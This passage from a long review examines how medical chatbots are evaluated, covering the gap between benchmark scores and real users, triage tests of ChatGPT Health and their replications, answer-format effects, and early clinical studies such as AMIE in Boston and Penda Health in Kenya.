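| Model's answer to one message in the participant's words | 83% | 12 | 87% |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation with the participant | 64% | 19 | 77% |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 | 53% |

The first two losses total 31 points and come from task assumptions, while the last is 30 points and comes from outcome assumptions. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and that closing the rest requires studies of people's behaviour.

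The 19-point loss is surprising, because a conversation lets the participant add missing facts. The loss may occur because a model focuses on the diagnosis when answering a single test prompt, but follows the user's questions in a conversation, even narrow ones about stress. In some transcripts, extra details also led the model to add wrong suggestions.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps. Nobody measured how models would score when talking at length with someone who had the doctor's full description, but suppose it were 90%. Switching to conversation first would then lower the score by 5 points, and switching to the participant's own words would lower it by another 26. The total for the two task assumptions would still be 31, but a developer looking at this version would work on incomplete reports first, whereas one looking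 at the published order would start with the conversation.

Raman and colleagues say that the total for task assumptions doesn't depend on the order of the steps, but this is true only if both task steps come before the outcome step. Suppose instead that participants read the model's answer to the doctor's full description and again keep 53% of the correct answers. Accuracy would fall from 95% to about 50% at that step, a loss of 45 points, which leaves only 16 points for the task assumptions. The claim that each group accounts for half the gap therefore depends partly on the chosen order. The survival rates in the table don't have this problem if each step removes a fixed share of the correct answers, and by that measure the final step is clearly the worst.

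The starting data are also uncertain. Bean and colleagues' own counts of chats that mentioned a relevant condition average 69%, not 64%, which would lower the task total to 26 points. The 30 points for outcome assumptions cover only the step from the chat to a written answer. They exclude any further loss between a person's decision and the outcome, because the trial has no data on health.

Even with these uncertainties, the decomposition helps explain why the simulated patients failed to reproduce real users' results. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, close to the 64% of real conversations in which the models named one. On average, the simulation roughly reproduced the losses during the conversation but missed most of the loss afterward. Language models tend to repeat a correct suggestion they have read, which people often don't do.

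Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a *BenchmarkCard*, a short form that records who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary facts, whether there is one message or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what the score measures. Anyone planning to use the model can then mark which of these match their setting. A card for HealthBench, for example, would show that its score does not measure what the user does next. After that, Raman and colleagues recommend checking the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations, then running behavioural studies or trials on the outcome assumptions most likely to matter.

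Critics could object that this is expensive and tells practitioners what they already know. The reply to the second objection is convincing. Most people would guess that patients write differently from doctors, but few could say whether that matters more than the difference between one message and a conversation. On cost, Raman and colleagues answer that the task checks need only a few samples, but the expense is in the outcome studies. They also haven't tested whether the cards would change anyone's decisions.

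### People with real symptoms

Bean and colleagues' participants earned £2.25 each and weren't ill, so they had no personal reason to read a long answer carefully. They also had to copy symptoms from a page into a chat, whereas Daniel can feel his. But the page gave them every relevant fact, and Daniel has already dismissed a relevant fact about himself. Real fear might also change how carefully people read, in either direction.

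Role-play affects the comparison between groups less, because the control group was role-playing too. It could still have disadvantaged chatbot users if retyping a scenario is more work than searching for one or two of its symptoms.

People also give chatbots incomplete reports outside role-play. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses HealthChat-11K, a collection of real health conversations with chatbots, and finds that users often leave out context and ask leading questions that invite the model to agree.

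The largest study of people asking about their own symptoms comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) offered a research chatbot to US Fitbit app users from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. It randomly assigned users to one of five versions, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions the model chose itself.

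The chatbot's list could be compared with a healthcare provider's diagnosis for 1,228 participants. The two versions based on standard medical questions included that diagnosis among their top five suggestions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 27.57% higher on average in the four interview versions than in the user-led one. If that figure is a relative difference, the user-led version was right about 59% of the time; if it means percentage points, about 47%.

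These results support part of the objection. In most cases, ordinary people with real symptoms gave the chatbot enough information for a good list of diagnoses, as long as it asked them for it. In a subset of 517 cases, clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

But *SymptomAI* measures whether the right condition came up in the chat, as does the second row of the table of trial results. That happened 66 to 73% of the time in Bean and colleagues' trial, so role-play may not have distorted this stage much. Breda and colleagues had no group without AI, and they didn't score what users concluded from the list or did about it, which is where performance fell the most in the trial. Their measure also depends on people correctly reporting what a doctor told them, and only 9% of those who completed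 a conversation reported a diagnosis.

### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now far behind the best models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

Better models alone would help with disposition, where the old ones were often wrong, but progress there has been uneven. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 vignettes and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best, o1-mini, reached 78% accuracy. Later reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising cases that people can treat at home. All of these models are well over a year old.

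A more promising argument is that newer chatbots ask more questions, which could bring out details that users omit. In Google's study *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people tried two chatbots on their own health questions. An ordinary one asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, while one designed to seek context asked specific questions in 96% of conversations. Users found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but the study did not measure whether the advice was right.

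Ordinary chatbots don't reliably behave this way, even in 2026. Pu and colleagues found that in the ChatGPT app, GPT-5.4 asked for more information less often than GPT-5.3 had. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages from four invented patients to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Each set-up produced 12 conversations. In 9 of the 12, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

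One patient wrote, with misspellings, that he was throwing up and might have food poisoning. All three models suggested home care and listed warning signs, but none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medication. The patient had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, so the vomiting could have been a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. When another patient opened with "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. Daniel's message falls between the two, because he mentions his chest but gives a harmless explanation.

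A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the number of conversations with early self-care advice from 9 to none in the same cases. Even with this instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. This is a very small demonstration, with one run per case and opening messages that physicians wrote to invite the mistake. Early advice also isn't always unsafe, and without any special instruction the models corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans once patients mentioned them. Still, the demonstration shows that current models can ask good questions but often don't by default.

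Questions also don't help people with the last step, acting on the answer, and may even make it harder. *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that a long reply mixing self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions doesn't make it easy for a lay reader to see what to do now.

A new trial could settle much of this, but none with a 2026 model and a control group without AI appears to have been published. Two registered trials come close:

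- *DeepSeek in China.* The registry entry for trial NCT07250516, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 adults who each read one of 48 vignettes, guessed the diagnosis and the urgency, and then guessed again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested 33 physicians and several models on the same cases. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published.
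- *An interviewing version of GPT-4o in Pakistan.* According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial in Lahore began in July 2026 with a planned 220 participants. Half of the design is an interface that asks about the patient's history and then answers in a fixed format, with possible conditions, their likelihood and a recommended level of care. The other half is the standard interface.

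The Chinese trial is large and covers a 2025 model, and asking for a first guess shows how much each person's answer changes. But it could favour DeepSeek, because the researchers excluded people who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot, but only those who finished in under three minutes with the search engine. This removes more of the hasty chatbot users, who may be the ones who read badly. The Lahore trial addresses both the incomplete report and the confusing answer. Both groups use GPT-4o, so any difference between them should come from the interface, but the trial won't show whether newer models do better.

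Repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with a current model would be fairly cheap. Collecting the data took eight weeks, and the participants' basic pay came to about £2,900, not counting staff, doctors and fees. The scenarios are public and may be in a model's training data, so new ones would be safer. The control group would also need some thought, because a search now often begins with an AI summary, which few people saw in 2024. The Lahore researchers switch these summaries off, which makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic.

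### Tone and disclaimers

If people struggle to pick out the right advice, a chatbot might help by sounding tentative when it is unsure, or by reminding them that it isn't a doctor. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Five of the answers were inaccurate. Of the 15, some sounded confident and others tentative, and seven carried a disclaimer.

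Participants noticed many of the errors but not all. For each inaccurate answer, between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that it was accurate. The most convincing one attributed the headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. For chest pain, 27% accepted the inaccurate answer and another 31% were neutral.

Tentative wording made almost no difference to how confident people thought the chatbot sounded. On a scale from 1 to 7, accurate answers averaged 5.4 when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1. People seem to have judged confidence largely by whether the advice seemed right to them, so adding "probably" to a wrong answer may not make anyone more cautious.

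The results for disclaimers are harder to interpret. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for those without. The 89% figure was for an answer that said heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. Most participants recognised that this was wrong, and that alone could explain their caution.

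Denecke and Gabarron describe their study as exploratory. They didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, everyone saw the answers in the same order, and the wording of the disclaimers differed. No clinician checked which answers were accurate. Their example of a correct reply to a week of worsening heartburn could be fatal for Daniel, because it names acid reflux and suggests an antacid without asking about any other symptom.

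These participants also only said what they would do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds that evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice likewise comes largely from what people say they intend to do. People say they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's, but their opinions of chatbots can differ from how well they do with them. In Bean and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, although they had been worse at naming the condition and no better at deciding where to go.

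## Whether a triage test measures the product or the answer format

Triage advice looks easier to test than its effect on people, because researchers can give a chatbot invented cases and compare its recommendations with doctors'. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health this way within days of its launch and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) then gave the same cases to other models. The share of missed emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the cases and asked for the answer.

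### The test of ChatGPT Health

Between 9 and 11 January 2026, a team from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, typed 960 messages into the product's website, each in a new conversation. They had written 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results and blood pressure. They sent each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance.

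Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct disposition for each vignette on a four-level scale. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes, and the headline results come from that half.

| Correct disposition | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% | |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
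| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | | 52% |

None of the errors on mild cases sent the patient to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of mild cases without measurements and 34% of those with them. It always advised a man with a sore throat to stay at home if his message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. That advice is defensible for someone who hasn't had the test, so the 65% figure probably overstates how often the product was too cautious.

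Reassurance from family or friends also affected the advice. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline disposition in 8 of 240 responses without a reassuring remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the published ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. But 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and only 21 of all 40 changes were towards less urgent care. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark, though the difference could be due to chance.

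The product can also show a banner linking to the US suicide and crisis helpline. For a man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message described only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal lab results. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts and describe the banner as inverted relative to risk. According to the counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a method in mind, 23 of 96 to patients with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a patient with passive thoughts. In each group, a single scenario accounted for every banner. The banner was clearly erratic, but seven scenarios are too few to show that it was more likely to appear for patients at lower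 risk.

### OpenAI's reply and the reviewers' objections

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a single triage recommendation from one prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The spokesperson also said that access was limited and that the company was still improving the model. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported the same objection and OpenAI's statement that it updates the model continuously.

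OpenAI is right about the prompt, but its reported reply includes no results from conversations, so it doesn't show that follow-up questions would have led to better advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues guess instead that a complete, tidy message should be the easiest case for the product, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as they did in the Oxford trial. Neither side tested its guess on ChatGPT Health.

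Reviewers raised the problem before publication. In the *Peer Review File* for this paper, one wrote that patients wouldn't type such prompts and suggested allowing open-ended answers, which the researchers could then map onto the scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen letter answers because they make the results reproducible and require less judgement from whoever reads them. They acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation but did not test open-ended answers. They confirmed that they had not tried any other wording of the prompt.

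### Why 64 responses are not 64 cases

The 52% figure comes from 33 misses in 64 responses to only four vignettes. Two described an asthma attack, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack in 15 of 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in 13 of 16 when it also gave measurements. It missed the ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses with lab results and in none of the 16 without them.

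Responses to the same vignette tend to agree, so a sixteenth response adds much less information than a new case would. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per vignette, which is 16. The correlation ρ is 0 if two responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different vignettes, and 1 if all the responses to a vignette are identical. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. Dividing 64 by 8.5 gives about 7.5, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as seven or eight separate cases.

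With 64 separate cases, the 95% margin of error around 52% would be about 12 percentage points, a range of 39% to 64%. With 7.5 cases, it is about 36 points, or roughly 16% to 87%. The counts for the four vignettes suggest that ρ was nearer 0.6, which would reduce the effective number of cases to about six, although four vignettes are too few to estimate ρ well.

Even this wide range accounts only for chance, not for the choice of diagnoses. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these new cases. Pooling the old and new emergencies gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses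 the researchers picked. In the final round of review, the same reviewer added that the model wasn't really tested 960 times if the variations hardly changed its output.

### A forced letter can create a failure

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies, with different results. In the first, they wrote 17 new scenarios with the help of language models and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of messages forced the model to answer with a letter and imposed the other restrictions. A second set read like messages from a patient and let the model answer freely, and two AI judges then converted each answer into a letter. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

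The difference was far larger in their asthma scenario. The researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

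This shows that forcing a model to answer with a letter can make it look as if it misses an emergency that it identifies when it answers in its own words. It doesn't show that this happened in the original test, because the scenario was new. The pattern across models changed on the original symptoms-only asthma prompt with its letter options. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department for all 16 variants, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for only 7.

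Claude Opus was also very sensitive to reassurance. It sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 8 variants without a reassuring remark, but in only 1 of 8 with one. ChatGPT Health never missed that vignette, so one model's results are a poor guide to how another will respond to the same remark.

### The replication on the original cases

An earlier version of the paper contained only this first study and argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer support that as a general claim because they did not find this effect in their second study. The second study used the 60 original vignettes without the variations in race, sex, reassurance or obstacles. The team rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content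 or its urgency.

Six models then answered each wording in two formats, a letter choice and free text. In the table, "missed" means the researchers scored the response as less urgent than "go to the emergency department now".

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% correct overall, 17% of emergencies missed | 80.6% correct overall, 35% of emergencies missed |
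| Patient's wording | 84.4% correct overall, 21% of emergencies missed | 78.7% correct overall, 50% of emergencies missed |

When the models answered with a letter, patient language did not worsen the results, and overall accuracy was slightly higher. With the original wording, answering in free text made little difference to overall accuracy. But combining patient language with free-text answers, which is closest to ordinary use, produced the lowest accuracy and the most missed emergencies.

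The researchers tested the six models through the API, and the app can behave differently. They did not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. Still, the published data allow a comparison on the four emergency vignettes. The table below shows missed emergencies, with a range where the two AI judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, letter | Six models, patient's wording, free text |
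|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with lab results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 to 9 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 to 5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The result for asthma with measurements is the best evidence against ChatGPT Health. Six other models received the same case under the same restrictions and chose the emergency department every time, so the format alone can't explain why ChatGPT Health missed it 13 times in 16. According to the team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than some of those in the replication.

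The other models' advantage shrinks when ChatGPT Health is compared with them only on the version of each vignette that they received. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies, or 25%, compared with 17% for the six other models. Across all 60 vignettes, it scored 80.0%, almost the same as their 81.8%.

### How to score "get seen today"

Every emergency that the six models missed in free text received the score "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but the answers were usually more urgent than that. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis. They advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or if the patient couldn't measure them.

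The scale has no level for "today", and the AI judges had instructions to score the main recommendation rather than the conditions attached to it. Their scoring was partly arbitrary. When the models answered the original wording of this case in free text, one judge counted one of the six answers as an emergency recommendation, and the other counted five.

Conditional advice can be safe. Someone with type 1 diabetes usually has a glucose meter, and the advice also covers those who don't. But conditional advice is harder to follow than an instruction to go to hospital. If a chatbot tells Daniel to see a doctor today, and to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to his arm, he will know to call one only if he reads the second part and connects it with the arm ache he has blamed on gardening. A judge who scores only the main recommendation may therefore be too harsh on the model but still come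 close to predicting what a hurried reader would do.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a keyword search to estimate that 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, and that 37% included a question. The test ended before anyone could reply, so their free-text condition is only the first turn of a conversation, as they say. It is no better a test of OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions than the original was.

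Doctors also disagree about the correct answers. A physician on the team reviewed 24 free-text answers, mostly difficult ones, and rated 20 of 23 as safe. For the 15 most contested answers, the physician's own choice of disposition fell within the original study's accepted range only 6 times. The physician didn't think the emergency department was the only reasonable advice for a man with asthma who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler.

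Asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, so the miss rate depends heavily on how the asthma vignettes are labeled. The original label is hard to dispute in the version with measurements. The man's oxygen was low, his peak flow (how fast he could breathe out) was 62% of his best and his carbon dioxide was raised, which the supplement lists as signs of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health pointed out the carbon dioxide but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The symptoms-only version removes the measurements but keeps the label. If doctors accepted either of the two most urgent dispositions for that version alone, 18 of 64 responses (28%) would count as misses. If they accepted either for both asthma vignettes, 5 (8%) would.

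### How sure a model must be before it says "emergency"

A model can recognise that a case may be an emergency and still not recommend the emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate these two steps. If someone can say how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a patient to hospital unnecessarily, decision theory gives the probability above which the model should recommend emergency care:

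threshold = cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, a chatbot should send a patient to hospital when the chance of an emergency is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A chatbot that puts the chance of a heart attack at 15% should therefore send the patient to hospital in the first case but not in the second, even though its medical judgement is the same.

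Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency in each of the original vignettes and, separately, for a recommendation. In the main analysis, the models gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time. When they told GPT-5 mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half, and needless referrals did not increase. They conclude that an unstated bias against over-referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage.

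This is plausible, and it would make the problem easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge. But the 95 to 99% figures depend on the same four emergency vignettes, so they are no more general than the original 52%. A threshold on GPT-5 mini's probabilities would also have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, at the same rate of needless referrals. Something besides the threshold was therefore wrong, and outsiders can't tell what, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the product's instructions and configuration.

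The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a prompt that asked models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to be seen. Compared with the plain letter format, accuracy on the patient-style vignettes rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 81.7% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures come from single runs, but a 15-point drop is too large to ignore.

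### Larger tests of the same question

A test with many more cases also found that models sound less urgent in prose than when they answer with a letter. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 914 cases from five public sources, including HealthBench, posts on a Reddit medical forum and the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. Twenty emergency physicians rated most of the cases, with five physicians rating each case. The study compared 12 models' letter answers with their ordinary replies on 527 cases that had one clear answer, about half of them emergencies.

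Replying in prose instead of with a letter reduced over-triage and increased under-triage in all 12 models. GPT-5.4 chose the right level for 77% of cases in both formats, but in prose its under-triage rate rose from 9% to 18% and its over-triage rate fell from 14% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7% of cases with letters and 26% in prose. In emergencies, the prose replies often began with less urgent advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down.

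An AI judge scored the replies here too, so some of the increase may again come from how it scored conditional advice. It agreed with the two human raters 75% and 84% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a person. The larger problem may be the assumption that each case has one correct answer. The physicians disagreed too much to settle on an answer in 217 of the 667 cases they rated (about a third).

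A test of psychiatric triage found a different pattern. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 112 vignettes covering 28 combinations of illness and risk at four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts in a long message, usually written as if by the patient. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in 763 of their 786 errors they recommended more urgent care than the case needed. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 20% right, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best in the middle of its scale.

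Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted for the repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots, so the confidence interval around the 5.5% runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. If the 415 responses had answered 415 separate cases, it would run from about 3% to 8%. A similar adjustment would have made the uncertainty in the ChatGPT Health figure much clearer.

They also repeated the test without lettered answer choices, asking for one sentence on what to do next and how soon. The chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies in this format, compared with 94% with letters. The result may differ from those of the other two studies because a single sentence that includes a time leaves little room for conditions, so the judge has less to interpret. If so, the ambiguity comes from long conditional answers rather than from prose itself. But the cases were also different, and nobody has tried the one-sentence format on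 the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't help find its errors. The psychiatric chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

### What survives of each claim

In January 2026, ChatGPT Health usually told a man with signs of impending respiratory failure that he could wait a day or two, while other models given the same prompt did not. The evidence does not support the broader claim that it misses half of emergencies, because that claim generalizes from two diagnoses to all emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a test on the same benchmark in which OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies.

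The answer format can't explain the erratic crisis banner either, because the two sets of messages about the man with suicidal thoughts used the same answer format and differed only in the lab results. The replication used models outside the product, so it couldn't test the banner.

OpenAI is right that a test which forbids questions doesn't measure a conversation. However, the evidence gives no reason to assume that the product would have looked safer if it had answered in ordinary prose, because every model in AcuityBench under-triaged more in that format. Testing OpenAI's defence requires letting the chatbot ask questions and get answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose doing this with scripted patient replies, so that every model would receive the same facts if it asked for them.

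They go too far themselves when they describe the changing rate as a property of the measurement rather than of the models. The models generated new answers for each format, so a model may actually have given less urgent advice in prose. As they acknowledge elsewhere, their design can't separate this from the effect of scoring. Newer models still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

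Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. The closest thing to one is their answers to the reviewers, which defend requiring a letter answer as a way to get reproducible results, not as a way to represent ordinary use. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health and to add children's cases, medication safety and languages other than English. It can't rerun the original comparison with questions allowed, because the version it tested in January is no longer publicly available.

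## Whether errors become harm when real patients are involved

The triage tests could not hurt anyone, because they used invented patients. A few research teams have tried AI advice with real patients, or with the people treating them, and none traced an injury to it. But in each study the AI could affect a patient's treatment only through a clinician, and the randomised trial with the best data on patients' health was too small to detect a rare harm.

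Research on whether errors harm real patients is scarce. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were randomised trials with real-world data.

### Process, decisions and health

Researchers can look for the effects of advice at different points. Process outcomes are how care looked, such as how complete the notes were, how experts rated them or how satisfied people were. Decision outcomes are what someone did, such as ordering a test or going to hospital. Health outcomes are what then happened to the patient, such as recovery, a hospital admission or death.

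Process and decision outcomes are quicker to collect than health outcomes, so researchers often use them as proxies. A proxy is useful only if improving it also improves health.

Five studies in clinics show how much the choice of outcome matters. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had patients in Boston talk to a chatbot before an appointment. Three studies took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi whose AI tool comments on clinicians' notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed past visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative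 AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial. Health workers in Kano, Nigeria, received similar AI feedback from Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

| Study | Design | Safeguard | Health outcome | Funding and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, Boston | 100 patients, no comparison group | A physician watched every chat live | No comparison | Alphabet, Google's parent company |
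| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya, review of records | 1,469 visits, no control group | Clinicians made all decisions | No injury found in Penda's records | Penda staff among the researchers |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 39,849 visits, with and without the tool | Clinicians made all decisions | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | Penda and OpenAI staff ran it |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya, randomised trial | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians | Clinicians made all decisions, and an independent board monitored safety | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without | Gates Foundation; OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice |
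| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | 660 patients, each with a plan from before and after AI feedback | A physician treated every patient independently | None | Gates Foundation and World Bank |

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* also names OpenAI as the funder of the 39,849-visit study.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic

AMIE is a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before their urgent care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It told them what might be wrong and, if they asked, which next steps to raise with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript.

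One of seven physicians watched each chat on a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to step in if they saw a danger to the patient or others, serious distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

The supervising physicians spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. A person at home would have had nobody to make these remarks. The supervisor also talked to each patient after the chat and corrected any errors, so the study can't show what patients would have done if nobody had corrected them.

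Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's first seven suggestions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment (90%). AMIE ranked it first for 55 (56%). The 56% figure is probably more relevant to people at home, who may take the first suggestion as the answer.

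The 90% figure may be slightly too high. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so it rested on clinical judgement, and the treating clinician could read AMIE's list before the visit. AMIE did somewhat worse on the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis, though the difference could be due to chance.

Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the treating clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans never reached a patient or clinician, so their effect on patients is unknown.

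### Two versions of one tool in Kenya

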